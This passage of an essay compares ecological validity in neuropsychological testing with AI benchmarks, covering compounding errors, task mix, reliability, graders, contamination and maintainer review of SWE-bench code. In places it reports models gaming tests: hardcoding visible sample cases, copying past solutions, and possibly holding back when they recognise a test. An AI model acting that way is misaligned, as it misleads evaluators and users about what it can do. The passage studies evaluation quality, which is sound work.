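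The 25% for the laboratory tasks is probably the least important of the three figures. Those tasks and the conventional tests were all timed, so people who work quickly under observation would tend to do well on both. The 12% for tasks at home is more impressive, because people had to remember the tasks and fit them into their own day. Performance at home was unrelated to the other two outcomes, so a researcher who had used only the questionnaire, as many do, would have learned little about how these people did at home.

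Even the home tasks differed somewhat from ordinary life. The researchers assigned them and paid $4 for each, and participants knew that someone would check the results. In Sackett's terms, performance on them was somewhere between typical and maximum.

The lifelike test is weak partly because its scores are noisy. Earlier studies found a test-retest reliability of 0.43 to 0.48, compared with 0.90 for the D-KEFS composite. By the formula above, even if both tests measured abilities that mattered equally in daily life, the D-KEFS would explain about twice as much variance. That would be a reason to build a longer or more consistent lifelike test, but clinicians using the present one have to rely on its noisy score.

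The test was also too easy for this group. Many healthy people score near the top, so it can't distinguish between them. Two participants scored below the normal range on a screening test for dementia. Without them, the correlation between the lifelike test and performance at home was about 0.20 in size and just missed significance (p = 0.055). That p-value is too close to the usual cut-off of 0.05 to show that the relation had disappeared, but it shows how much the result depended on two people.

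The participants were mostly white, well educated and cognitively healthy, whereas Shallice and Burgess designed the original test for patients with frontal-lobe damage. The Utah researchers acknowledge that the lifelike test might predict daily functioning better in such patients, and that the full battery it comes from might predict it better than this one test.

A smaller experiment with younger adults didn't favour either kind of test. The researchers randomly assigned 59 people aged 18 to 49 to a conventional battery or to one supposedly more relevant to daily life, which included the Six Elements task and a planning task about visiting a zoo. Neither battery was strongly related to the problems people reported in their own lives. The only significant prediction was of trouble regulating emotions, and it came from a gambling task and a measure of people's reactions to sudden noise rather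 than from the tasks most like planning a day. With about 30 people per battery, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference, and it relied on the kind of self-report that Buchanan's results call into question.

The most favourable result for lifelike tests comes from a planning task. In *A Clinic-Based Measure of Everyday Planning Ability*, Brown and Schmitter-Edgecombe gave 65 older adults a story about an overnight trip, with rules and complications to allow for. During a video call, the participants planned on paper what they would pack and prepare. Between sessions, they carried out a parallel version of the task at home.

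These two tasks are about as similar as a test and an everyday activity can be, yet their scores correlated at only 0.35, so one explained about 12% of the variance in the other. The paper version was also unrelated to another measure of everyday planning. Even so, adding it to a set of executive tests and a measure of general cognition improved predictions of how people did on the home task. That is not very surprising, since the two tasks had nearly the same content. The paper version also improved predictions of how well people said they functioned in daily life, which is more interesting because daily life involves much more than packing. Brown and Schmitter-Edgecombe want more research before clinicians rely on the paper version.

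### Evidence behind the label

Many articles describe lifelike tests as ecologically valid despite these mixed results. Suchy and colleagues trace this partly to a 1998 article in which Burgess and colleagues called tests that formalise real-world activities "inherently ecologically valid". Some later articles repeated the idea, which implies that nobody needs to check whether a lifelike test predicts daily functioning.

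A companion review, *Pitfalls in research on ecological validity of novel executive function tests* (2024), examined 32 articles that claimed to demonstrate the ecological validity of a new lifelike test. Only 19 based the claim on how well the test predicted people's functioning. The others used evidence such as correlations with other tests, participants' opinions of the test, or differences between patients and healthy people. Such group differences are weak evidence of ecological validity, because patients with brain damage do worse than healthy people on many tests, lifelike or not.

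The 19 articles that did look at daily functioning also had problems. The overwhelming majority used rating scales as the outcome, had small samples and didn't correct for multiple comparisons. If a team checks 20 unrelated pairs of measures at the usual 5% threshold, it should expect about one to look significant by chance. The review found the poorest methods in studies of "naturalistic" tests, which intuitively seem the most realistic.

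As in Ziemnik and Suchy's study of medication, resemblance to daily life was neither necessary nor sufficient for a test to predict functioning. The trip-planning task improved on the predictions of conventional tests and the Modified Six Elements Test did not, a difference nobody could have foreseen by looking at the two tasks. The Utah researchers would drop the term "ecological validity" altogether. Under a definition that requires resemblance, the D-KEFS could never qualify as ecologically valid, however well it predicted whether someone would pay the bills on time.

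## Properties of AI tests that could separate scores from use

The neuropsychological evidence shows that a test can look nothing like daily life and still predict it. AI tests may also differ from real use in many ways that don't matter. A difference matters only if it makes the system do better or worse on the test than in use, or if it leads people to read more into the score than it supports. Eight differences could plausibly do one or the other. Most would make scores too high, some can push them either way, and weak elicitation makes them too low.

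### Goals and stopping points in the prompt

A benchmark prompt usually states the goal, supplies the material and defines what counts as finished, as the examiner did for patients like EVR. In ordinary work, people often have to settle these things themselves. A manager who asks why customers are leaving hasn't said which customers to look at, what would count as an explanation or how long to spend on it. A test that settles these questions in advance leaves out part of the job. If that part is hard for AI systems, their scores will overstate how well they do work that includes it.

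AI agents seem to have difficulty when a task gives them little structure or prompting. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), from the evaluation organisation METR, reports much lower performance on less structured, "messier" tasks. *ASIWorld* (2026) tested agents in a simulated world where they had to find food, build and fight. Every agent that ran out of food eventually foraged and ate, and every builder whose site the game rejected eventually found a valid one. But agents struggled with work in several stages when no error message prompted the next step, and they overlooked details from instructions they had read early on. Shallice and Burgess described something similar in patients who could form an intention but needed a cue to act on it later, though the cause may be quite different in an agent.

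Benchmark prompts also supply facts that a worker would have to find. In a 2025 essay on METR's results, the research organisation Epoch AI asks why people still write their own emails when AI systems can write good ones so quickly. A reply about a job depends on whether the person replying wants the job and when they are free, and a follow-up to a conversation depends on what people said in it. A benchmark would put those facts in the prompt.

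### Short, separate episodes

Most benchmarks start each task afresh, so a mistake on one can't affect the next. In a long project, an early mistake can spoil everything that depends on it. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) work out the simplest case in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*. Suppose a system gets each step right with probability *p*, whatever happened before, and never repairs a mistake. Its chance of completing *t* steps without an error is *p*ᵗ.

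A system that gets each step right 99% of the time has a 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, chance of getting through 100 steps. At 99.9% per step, the chance is about 90%. On a benchmark of single steps, these two systems would score less than one percentage point apart. The number of steps that a system can complete half the time is ln(0.5)/ln(*p*), where *p* is its success rate per step. This is about 69 steps at 99% and 693 at 99.9%. Short tests therefore overstate how well a system will do on long work and understate how much a small improvement helps.

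Recovery from errors changes these figures a great deal, because mistakes count only if the agent doesn't repair them before they do damage. An agent that repairs nine in ten of its mistakes in time does as well as one that makes a tenth as many and repairs none.

| Success per step | Share of mistakes repaired | Chance of completing 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | None | 37% |
| 99% | Half | 61% |
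| 99% | Nine in ten | 90% |
| 99.9% | None | 90% |

Current agents don't seem to come close to nine in ten. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) found that 69.5% of runs with a mistake never recovered to solve the task. In 38.5% of them, the agent's reasoning never flagged the error.

*When to Intervene?* (2026) examined 727 runs that contained errors. Agents finished the task in 60.0% of the runs where they recovered from every error, 18.0% of those where they recovered from only some, and 20.6% of those where they recovered from none, so partial recovery brought no visible benefit. The 60.0% may partly reflect easier tasks, on which agents would recover and finish more often. The formula is too pessimistic in one respect, because agents can finish some tasks despite errors they never recover from.

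*Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026) tested recovery on computer tasks that involve several applications. Six agents each took over partway through their own failed runs, with no warning that anything was wrong. Claude Opus 4.8 recovered completely in at most 7.7% of cases. Noticing an error helped only a little, as runs in which the agent recognised one passed 15.6% of the time, compared with 12.2% for the rest. Ordinary scores did not reliably predict which agents would notice errors. Kimi-K3 solved 66.9% of another benchmark's tasks within three attempts from a clean start, but recognised only 7.8% to 18.5% of the errors in its own failed runs. Recovery is probably more common in ordinary work, since this test used only runs that had already failed.

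The formula also assumes that accuracy stays the same throughout a task. Sinha and colleagues checked this with a task that required no planning. They gave each model a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with whole numbers. At every turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. Nearly all the models got the first step right almost every time. But without intermediate reasoning, even the best model made a mistake within 15 turns more than half the time.

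Part of the problem was that mistakes led to more mistakes. The more wrong answers the researchers planted in the record of earlier turns, the lower the accuracy was at turn 100. Models that reason at length before answering did not show this effect.

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, found that a constant chance of failure for each minute a human would need could explain why agents succeeded less often on longer tasks in METR's results. Under this half-life model, an agent that completed half of all one-hour tasks would complete a quarter of two-hour tasks. The model also implies that the tasks an agent completes 80% of the time are about a third as long as those it completes half the time, but METR's figure was roughly a fifth. This suggests that the failure rate is highest early in a task and falls later. If so, the model overestimates success on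 short tasks and underestimates it on very long ones.

With enough checking, an AI system can complete a very long task. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes a system that solved the 20-disk Tower of Hanoi, which takes over a million moves, without an error. The system generated at least three answers for each move and chose between them by a vote. Without the vote, even 99.9% accuracy per move would have left almost no chance of success. Voting works well for a puzzle, where each move is right or wrong and the answers are easy to compare, but it would be much harder to apply to the decisions in a marketing plan.

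### A different mix of tasks

A benchmark score is an average over the tasks that its makers chose. Suppose a system succeeds on 95% of well-specified tasks and 40% of open-ended ones. On a benchmark where 80% of the tasks are well specified, it scores

0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 40% = 84%.

A company with only 30% well-specified work can expect

0.3 × 95% + 0.7 × 40% = 56.5%.

The benchmark can also underestimate performance. For example, a company with 95% well-specified work would see a success rate of about 92%, which is higher than the benchmark score.

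The mix of tasks can also reverse a ranking. A rival system that succeeds on 70% of both kinds of task scores 70% on the benchmark, below the first system's 84%. But the rival is the better choice for any company where less than about 55% of the work is well specified.

Gans (2026), in *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, recommends this kind of calculation as a correction. "Jagged" describes performance that varies sharply between tasks that seem similar. If developers publish a score for each category of task, users can weight the categories by their own work:

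expected score in use = sum over categories of (share of the user's work × score in that category).

In *Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, Gans (2026) also finds that losses in use exceed losses on the benchmark exactly when the system does worst on the tasks an organisation gives it most often. Reweighting corrects only the mix of tasks, and still assumes that the benchmark's open-ended tasks are about as hard as the organisation's own.

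Gans argues that users tend to meet a system's weak spots more often than benchmarks do. The system is like a bridge whose pylons are the things it knows and whose planks sag more the longer they are. If 2-metre and 8-metre spans alternate, the average span is 5 metres. But someone walking across spends 20% of the distance on short spans and 80% on long ones, so the average span underfoot is 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8 metres, an effect known as the inspection paradox. A benchmark that tests every span once reflects the 5-metre average, while users experience the 6.8-metre one. With twice as many pylons, the spans shrink to 1 and 4 metres, but users still spend 80% of the distance on the longer ones.

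In the full model, the pylons stand at random points along a line, and the user's average error is twice the benchmark's. More generally, the multiplier is 1 + CV², where CV is the standard deviation of the gaps between pylons divided by their mean. The multiplier for the bridge is 1.36. With a multiplier of two, an organisation that can tolerate an average error of 10 might adopt a system with a benchmark error of 7, and its staff would face an average error of 14.

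The doubling is derived from assumptions, not measured. It requires users' tasks to be spread evenly along the line and the benchmark to give every gap equal weight. But developers have good reason to work hardest on the tasks people request most. If they succeed, most of users' tasks will fall near the pylons, and benchmarks that include many rare tasks could be too pessimistic.

Existing benchmarks don't match the mix of human work. Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?*, used language models to sort tasks from 43 agent benchmarks by occupation and skill. The tasks were concentrated in computing and mathematics, which account for 7.6% of US employment. Management accounted for 1.4% of the benchmark examples and legal work for 0.3%, although 88% of management work and 70% of legal work is digital. The researchers attribute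 this largely to convenience, since test-makers favour tasks with clear instructions and easily checked answers.

This doesn't prove that agents are worse at management than at programming. But tasks with easily checked answers are also easier to train on, so a programming score probably overstates how well agents would do in the rest of the economy. As an extreme example of how misleading one field can be, Epoch AI points out that, by a similar analysis of chess, AI systems of the early 1990s could already do work that takes people hours or days.

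### Averages that hide unreliability

Users may not be able to predict an AI's next attempt from its average score, even if that average is accurate. Suppose two agents both score 50%. One always succeeds on the same half of the tasks and always fails on the rest, while the other has an even chance on every task. People can learn which jobs to give the first agent, but they have to check everything the second one does.

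*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) measures this difference by running each task several times. If an agent succeeds in a share *p* of the runs, its consistency on that task is (2*p* − 1)². The first agent above would score 1 and the second 0.

Researchers tested 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two benchmarks. GAIA consists of general assistant tasks, and τ-bench simulates customer service. Each model did every task five times, and all of them had low consistency. The researchers also reworded the instructions, for example from "cancel my subscription" to "end my plan". Many models were sensitive to the rewording, even though most coped well when the researchers made their tools fail at random. A benchmark with one wording and one run per task would miss both problems.

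Overall reliability improved only slightly over the two years, and much less than accuracy. It improved moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. Each benchmark used only one scaffold, so agents might be more reliable in a different one.

How much this matters depends on whether anyone checks the work. Rabanser and colleagues point out that an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be useful as an assistant but unacceptable when working on its own. Requiring a higher success rate also shortens the tasks an agent can take on. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that a system that succeeds at one-hour tasks half the time could reach 99% success only on tasks shorter than a minute. This is a rough extrapolation because METR had too little data on such high success rates.

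Averages can hide differences between people as well as between runs. *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021) warns that an overall score may hide poor performance for minority groups. For example, a system that is right 98% of the time for nine-tenths of its users and 68% of the time for the rest averages 95%.

### Graders that check part of the job

An automatic grader can check only what its makers specified. Software tests show whether code gives the right output for certain inputs, but usually not whether it is secure or easy to maintain. A system can therefore pass with part of the job undone, which makes its score too high. *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured* (Mondal and Bhardwaj, 2026) cites research that found security vulnerabilities in nearly 40% of the solutions from code-generating systems with high pass@k scores.

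Pass@k, a common metric for programming, counts a problem as solved if any of *k* attempts passes the tests. This can make a system look better than it will seem in use. If each attempt independently has a 30% chance of success, pass@5 is 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83%. A user who can't tell which of the five attempts is right, and so picks one at random, has only a 30% chance of getting a correct one.

A grader that checks only the end of a run can miss a failure. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* found that a failed run could still end on a step that looked correct.

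Graders also mark good work as wrong. Rabanser and colleagues report that 24 of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench had errors such as wrong answer keys or ambiguous instructions. When they left those tasks out, accuracy rose significantly for every model.

### No user, colleague or opponent

In most benchmarks, the AI system works alone from a clear written request. Real users leave things out, change their minds and decide what to do with the answer. A benchmark score could therefore overstate how well the system works for people who forget to mention an important fact or misread a good answer, and understate it for people who spot a mistake and ask for another attempt.

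Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues found that agent benchmarks largely leave out dealing with other people, which is part of most jobs. A benchmark that omits this gives little basis for predicting how well an agent would negotiate a deadline or find out who in an office can answer a question.

A task is usually harder for a model when it faces an opponent. A fraudster whose request is refused can try something else, but a fixed list of harmful requests doesn't change in response to refusals. Safety scores from fixed lists therefore probably overstate how well a model resists determined attackers.

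The prompts in safety benchmarks may differ from those a model receives in use. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) compared the prompts in two leading public safety benchmarks, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 real user queries. The benchmarks covered a narrow range of hostile prompts and did not represent ordinary traffic. The comparison can't show how much the benchmark prompts differ from what serious attackers would send, and the risk of catastrophe depends mostly on those attackers. A model that gives no harmful answers on such a benchmark could be safe in use, but that conclusion needs a separate argument linking benchmark results to real use.

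### Training and selection on the test

In *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence*, Nguyen (2026) gives two conditions for a good score to carry over to other settings. The model must not have trained on the test data, and it must have learned the concept the test is meant to measure. The first condition is hard to check, because companies train models on enormous datasets that may include the questions. The second can fail even when the model has not seen the test data. In one study, image classifiers were much more likely to recognise a cow standing on grass than one on a beach.

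Developers can raise a score without copying any questions. *How to game the METR plot* counts only six METR tasks that take two to four hours, most of them from cybersecurity contests. Descriptions of such tasks are public, so a company could lengthen its model's measured time horizon by training it on similar contests. The model would get better at cybersecurity, but the longer horizon would overstate its progress at everything else. Companies can also cheat outright. According to *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, Baidu cheated on the image-recognition benchmark ImageNet to inflate its marketing claims.

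Releasing the highest-scoring of several versions of a model can inflate the published score, even if nobody trains on the test. Suppose a developer makes 20 equally good versions, and their scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of about two points. If the developer releases the version with the highest score and publishes that score, it will be, on average, nearly four points above the model's true level. The choice of benchmark matters as well. Nguyen describes the "benchmark lottery", the hypothesis that small changes in which tasks a benchmark includes can substantially change how methods rank.

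### Weak elicitation

A score can be far too low when testers do too little to elicit a model's abilities. Sinha and colleagues measured how many steps of their adding task models could do in a single reply. Without intermediate reasoning, DeepSeek-V3 failed at even four steps. Its reasoning version, R1, managed more than 100, and GPT-5 with reasoning managed over 2,100. Anyone who tested only the models that answered immediately would have badly underestimated what AI systems could do in 2025.

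This kind of error matters most in tests for dangerous capabilities, because a determined attacker may put in more effort than the testers did. The error could be worse if a model recognizes that it is being tested and holds back. Ordinary customers may have the opposite problem, because a company might use expensive settings and a carefully built scaffold to get its published score. Someone who types a quick question into a cheaper version shouldn't expect the same results.

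### The framework in *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured*

Mondal and Bhardwaj group the problems differently. From 28 deployment cases they identify three recurring failures of evaluation:

- Proxy displacement: evaluators treat a convenient metric as a measure of something more complex, without evidence that it is one.
- Temporal collapse: they mistake success in the short term, or with AI help, for a lasting ability.
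- Distributional concealment: they report an average that hides failures for particular groups or settings.

Proxy displacement largely overlaps with partial graders, and distributional concealment overlaps with task mix and unreliable averages. Temporal collapse is new because it concerns the person using the system. For example, a student may write better essays with an AI tutor and worse ones after losing access to it. A test of the tutor alone could not detect this, however realistic it was.

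They therefore want evaluators to measure utility, which they define as the change in someone's ability to reach a goal:

utility = capability after using the system − capability before.

"Before" can mean either the person's ability before they first used the system or their unaided ability at the time of measurement. These two baselines can give opposite answers. Suppose a student scores 60 on essays before getting the tutor. Three months later, the student scores 80 with it and 55 without it. The tutor's immediate benefit is 25 points, but the student's unaided score has fallen by five. Without a comparison to similar students who never used the tutor, we can't tell whether it caused that drop, since the later essays might have been harder.

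In this framework, capability is a list of separate measures, such as decision quality and retention, which evaluators report for each group of users. Mondal and Bhardwaj illustrate this with an imaginary coding assistant that solves 89% of benchmark problems and speeds up work by 32%. Based on the usual evidence, such as the benchmark score and speedup, the company would adopt the assistant for everyone, but the invented utility scores are +0.4 for senior engineers, −0.3 for juniors and −0.5 for security review.

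Mondal and Bhardwaj welcome harder and less contaminated benchmarks, but argue that these won't be enough, because making a test harder can't make fluent answers correct, and a fixed test can't track how a person changes over time. Both points seem right.

A more serious difficulty is that a year-long study of a model may finish after most customers have moved to its successor. Mondal and Bhardwaj propose simulating users with language models, which would take days of computing instead of months of fieldwork. But the simulated users might share the blind spots of the system under test, which they call the sharpest objection. They would first check the simulators against data from real deployments, and would not certify a system on simulation alone. So the slow studies would still be necessary, at least at first.

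They also conclude that, where the stakes are more than trivial, benchmark performance is necessary but not sufficient evidence of utility. "Necessary" is too strong because, as the task-mix example shows, a system with a mediocre overall score can suit a user whose work falls in its strong categories.

### Where the comparison with patients breaks down

The patient EVR had the same brain when he took tests as when he couldn't choose a restaurant. An AI model's setup can differ between testing and use, because a company can change the scaffold, the instructions or the amount of reasoning at any time. Some of the gap between test scores and performance in use may come from testing one configuration and selling another. Testers can remove that part of the gap by testing the product people use, a remedy that has no equivalent in neuropsychology.

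Training makes AI tests lose their validity sooner than tests for patients. Patients have little reason to practise card sorting, but AI developers have commercial reasons to improve published scores and can train a model on thousands of similar tasks. A benchmark that predicted real performance well for one generation of models could stop doing so for the next because developers had started to rely on it. Researchers would therefore have to repeat validation studies much more often for AI tests than for clinical tests.

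Abilities also correlate differently in people and in models. Someone who can solve research-level mathematics problems can reliably compare two decimals, but Nguyen notes that AI systems have solved such problems and still asserted that 9.11 is greater than 9.9. An exam that predicts how well people will do a job may depend on correlations between abilities that don't hold in a model, so its success with people is weak evidence that it will predict how well AI will do the job.

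Models are much easier to experiment on than patients. The Six Element Test is new to a patient only the first time, but researchers can run a model on the same task hundreds of times with no memory of earlier attempts, changing one thing at a time. Sinha and colleagues could rewrite a model's record of its own past answers to see how errors in it affected the model, which nobody could do with a patient.

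Rerunning a test measures one model more precisely, but a thousand runs of the same model still count as one system when researchers ask whether higher-scoring systems do better in use. Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models, which would be a small sample by the standards of the neuropsychological studies, and the models are not fully independent because they came from only three companies.

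## Experiments that change the grader or the setting

Researchers can save an AI system's answers and regrade them by a different standard. If the score drops, the change in grading must be the reason, because the answers are the same. Researchers can also keep the questions and the grader the same and change something about the setting, such as whether the system can see the tests. These experiments don't measure performance in real use, but they help show how much a single difference between a test and real use matters.

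### Maintainers in place of automatic tests

Most of this research concerns programming, and much of it uses SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. Each task gives the model a description of a real issue, such as a reported bug, and the code from before the issue was fixed. The model has to change the code to fix it. According to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), the automatic grader runs two sets of tests that the model never sees. One set fails on the old code and should pass once the model has fixed the issue, and the other checks that the change hasn't broken anything else. The model gets credit only if every test passes.

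The people who run the projects, called maintainers, expect more than that. When a programmer submits a change to the code, a maintainer reviews it and decides whether to merge it into the main version. In March 2026 METR published a study that applied both standards to the same code. Four maintainers from three of the projects (scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest) reviewed 296 changes that AI models had written for 95 of the tasks. The models were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.

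The maintainers worked on GitHub, as they would in a normal review, and METR didn't tell them who or what had written each change. They couldn't run the project's usual automated checks, but they knew the changes had passed a set of tests. METR asked them to overlook missing tests in the submission, which favoured the models. Nearly all the changes they saw had passed the automatic grader, and METR counted the rest as rejected.

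Reviewers sometimes turn down good code, so METR also gave 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged to the maintainers, who accepted 68% of them. METR then divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a rate of 34% became 50%. The grader's scores needed no adjustment because every human-written change passes the tests.

After the adjustment, the models' acceptance rates averaged 24.2 percentage points below their automatic scores (standard error 2.7). Without it, the gap was 34.9 points. These two figures imply that, of an average model's changes, about 58% passed the tests and the maintainers accepted about 23%, which the adjustment raises to 33%. The maintainers therefore accepted roughly 40% of the AI-written changes that passed, compared with 68% of the human-written ones.

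Many of the maintainers' rejections of human-written changes were probably near misses, since on average they rated these changes as 90% of the way to being acceptable. The 68% baseline therefore doesn't necessarily mean that their decisions were close to arbitrary. Even when METR applied a more lenient standard, passing any change that a maintainer rated as more than 80% of the way there, the models scored only about half as well as they did with the automatic grader. A more serious worry is that some maintainers may have recognised the human-written changes, which were already part of their projects. That would make the baseline too high and the adjusted gap too large.

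The maintainers rejected passing changes mainly because the code was verbose or ignored the project's conventions, because it broke other parts of the project, or because it didn't properly fix the issue. Tests can't be expected to catch poor style, but they are supposed to catch the other two problems. The reasons varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but the maintainers judged that more of its passing changes failed to fix the issue. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved on Claude Opus 4 mostly in code quality, where GPT-5 was substantially weaker than the Claude models.

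METR also checked whether the gap between automatic scores and acceptance rates was growing. Automatic scores rose 9.6 points a year faster, but the standard error was 5.5 and the result depends heavily on which changes are included.

| Changes included | Average gap (percentage points) | How much faster automatic scores rose (points per year) |
|---|---|---|
| All | 24.2 | 9.6 |
| Only from models that led the field at release | 20.6 | 4.1 |
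| scikit-learn | 18.3 | −12.1 |
| Sphinx | 23.3 | 21.4 |
| pytest | 43.1 | 23.7 |

The gap is large in every row, but the trend reverses for scikit-learn, and METR calls the evidence on the trend weak. The choice of grader also changes METR's estimate of a model's time horizon, the length of task it can complete half the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5's time horizon was about 50 minutes when the automatic grader judged its work and about 8 minutes when maintainers did, though the benchmark's range of task lengths is too narrow for precise estimates.

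The agents had only one attempt, whereas a human programmer would usually get comments from the reviewer and try again. METR therefore does not claim to have found a fundamental limit on what the models can do, and thinks better prompting could solve many of the style problems. The study measures the difference between passing tests and passing a first review, so it doesn't show how many of the rejected changes would have been merged after a round or two of comments.

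In METR's *Research Update*, an earlier and much smaller study from August 2025, an agent based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two large projects. The tasks came from METR's trial of how AI tools affect developers' speed. The agent passed the human-written tests 38% of the time. METR staff examined 15 of the agent's changes and found none ready to merge, although four had passed the human-written tests. Those four all lacked adequate tests of their own, and three had poor documentation.

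METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to get one of those four ready to merge. The tasks had taken the projects' developers an average of 1.3 hours, so an unmergeable change could still save someone considerable time. These estimates are rough, and both projects have unusually high standards. The tasks were also bigger than those in the 2026 study, with the human versions averaging more than 500 lines of changed code, compared with about 17 in that study.

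### Other evidence on merging, and newer models

Real projects show a similar pattern, though without the same controls. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) looked at changes submitted to five projects in the first half of 2025. Maintainers merged 41% of the 1,059 changes from agents and 80% of the 953 from people. The agents and people did not work on the same tasks, which may explain some of the difference.

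A merge is a more realistic standard than a set of tests, but maintainers also make mistakes, so it doesn't prove that the code works as intended. The same study measured 30 merged changes that were meant to make software faster. Eighteen produced the intended improvement on the main workload, while nine either made no significant difference or made performance worse.

*SWE-Gate* (2026) turns some of the requirements that maintainers raise during review, such as compatibility with existing code, into a second set of tests. Many of the changes that passed the ordinary tests failed these, so a low acceptance rate reflects more than reviewers' taste.

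The newest model in METR's 2026 study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, and later models probably do better with maintainers. METR also took the changes from Epoch AI runs that used a fairly basic scaffold. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* reports that a major upgrade to the scaffold, environments and token limits in February 2026 improved scores significantly. METR guesses that a better scaffold would help about equally under both graders, which would leave the gap about the same.

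Newer models have been tested on FrontierCode, a benchmark that Cognition, which sells coding agents, built partly in response to METR's findings. Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing FrontierCode*, had maintainers write down what they would require before merging a change, and graded models against those requirements. On the 100 hardest tasks, Claude Opus 4.8 led with 34.3% in June 2026. By October, Claude Opus 5.5 had reached 54.6 on a revised version, according to LLM Reference's *FrontierCode 1.1 Main*. The comparison is rough because the revised version gives no credit to runs flagged for unfair use of the internet, as Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* explains. Models seem to be getting better at meeting maintainers' standards, but their scores on ordinary tests have risen too, so we can't tell from these results whether the gap between the two has narrowed.

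### Faulty tests and leaked answers

METR assumed that maintainers would have rejected any change that failed the tests. It checked this assumption on 31 failed changes covering 27 issues and found that the tests had wrongly rejected valid changes for only one issue. OpenAI's audit of the same benchmark, published in February 2026, found many more faulty tests.

OpenAI examined 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of them. In one, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which the task description never mentions, so a model that fixes the problem with a function of any other name fails. Another task describes one bug, but its tests come from a human fix for three. Models often fixed the described bug and failed because of the other two.

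These faults make scores too low, and they could also make METR's gap look too large. The 82 tasks are 16.4% of the benchmark. Suppose METR's sample had the same share of these tasks, and the tests wrongly failed every model on all of them. If maintainers would have accepted 40% of the failed changes, as they did with the changes that passed, the acceptance rate would rise by 0.164 × 40, or 6.6 points, which becomes about 10 after the adjustment. Even on these generous assumptions, more than half of the 24-point gap would remain.

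OpenAI also found a problem that makes scores too high. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the description didn't specify. The model's reasoning included the possibility that this parameter had been added around version 4.1 of the software, which suggests that it had learned about the real fix in training.

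To see how common this was, OpenAI used GPT-5 to prompt three other models about every task, with up to 15 turns to draw out what they had memorized. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could all reproduce the human fix or exact details of the problem for some tasks. Gemini did so for one task from only the task's ID. OpenAI found signs that models did better on tasks that were in their training data, but didn't estimate how many points this added to their scores. Contamination may also have raised METR's acceptance rates, since a model that has memorized the merged fix can submit something a maintainer would accept.

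OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, but withdrew that recommendation in July 2026. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's 731 public tasks are broken. Human reviewers put the figure at 34.1%, and a review by AI agents, with a researcher making the final judgement, put it at 27.4%. A separate audit, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, found that 15% to 24% of the tasks were unsolvable. Some of the faults raise scores and others lower them.

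| Problem | What goes wrong | Usual effect on the score |
|---|---|---|
| Overly strict tests | Correct code fails over details the task didn't specify | Too low |
| Underspecified task | Tests require something the model couldn't reasonably infer | Too low |
| Misleading task | The description points to the wrong behaviour | Too low |
| Low-coverage tests | Incomplete fixes pass | Too high |
| Contamination | The model has seen the answer | Too high |

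The best score on SWE-Bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Human reviewers considered 65.9% of the tasks sound and said that low-coverage tests were the main problem in another 9.4%. A model that passed all of these tasks and no others would score about 75%, or about 77% using the AI agents' figures. If the audit is right, the best model must have passed some tasks on which a correct solution could easily fail. It may have guessed the missing details or already had access to them. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the testing firm Artificial Analysis had dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' records of past changes.

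### Hidden cases and visible tests

Contamination gives a model the answers before the test begins. An agent can also fit its work too closely to examples it gets during the task. *AgentSWE* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) measured this by grading the same finished work on cases the agent had seen and cases it hadn't.

In ten of the tasks, a coding agent had to build another agent from a written description, such as one that translates scientific PDFs. It could score its program on two sample cases up to ten times. The program was then frozen and run on six hidden cases. Five models each attempted all ten tasks. Eleven of the 50 runs finished with at least 90 out of 100 on the sample cases but averaged only 9.9 on the hidden ones. One program had the two sample cases written into its code. The best model averaged 19.1 on the hidden cases across all ten tasks.

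Most of the drop came from outright failures. In 58% of the hidden runs that left a record, the program produced no valid result, usually because it stopped with an error. But the hidden cases covered parts of the description that the sample cases left out, so they may simply have been harder. The experiment therefore doesn't separate fitting the work to the samples from skipping requirements that the samples didn't check.

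Five other tasks separate these better. In those tasks, the agent had to improve an existing agent, and the sample and hidden cases came from the same pool. The chosen versions gained 13.1 points on the sample cases but only 1.8 on the hidden ones. Some of this gap was due to luck, because the researchers kept whichever version did best on the samples, often by a margin of one case or none. But in 14 of the 25 runs, they found that the agent had tailored its work to the kinds of task it could see. In the most extreme example, DeepSeek-V4-Pro gained 59.4 points on the samples and lost 15.1 on the hidden cases.

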